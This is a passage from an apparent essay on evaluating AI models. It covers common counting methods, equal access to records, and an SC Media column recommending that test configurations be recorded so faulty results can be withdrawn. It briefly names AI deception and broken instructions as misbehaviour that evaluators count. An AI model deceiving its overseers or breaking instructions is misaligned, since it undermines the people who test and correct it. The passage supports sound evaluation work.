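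Pooling findings also requires common methods. If one evaluator counts every broken instruction as misbehaviour and another counts only deliberate deception, adding up their results will be meaningless. The companies would also have to give evaluators access to similar records, since a low count may only mean that the evaluator saw fewer records.

Sharing evaluators and methods also spreads their mistakes. According to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, Irregular traced the incidents that several of its customers disclosed this summer to the same problem in one test scenario. The column recommends that evaluators record the configuration behind each test run, so that if they discover a fault months later, they can tell every affected customer which results to discard.
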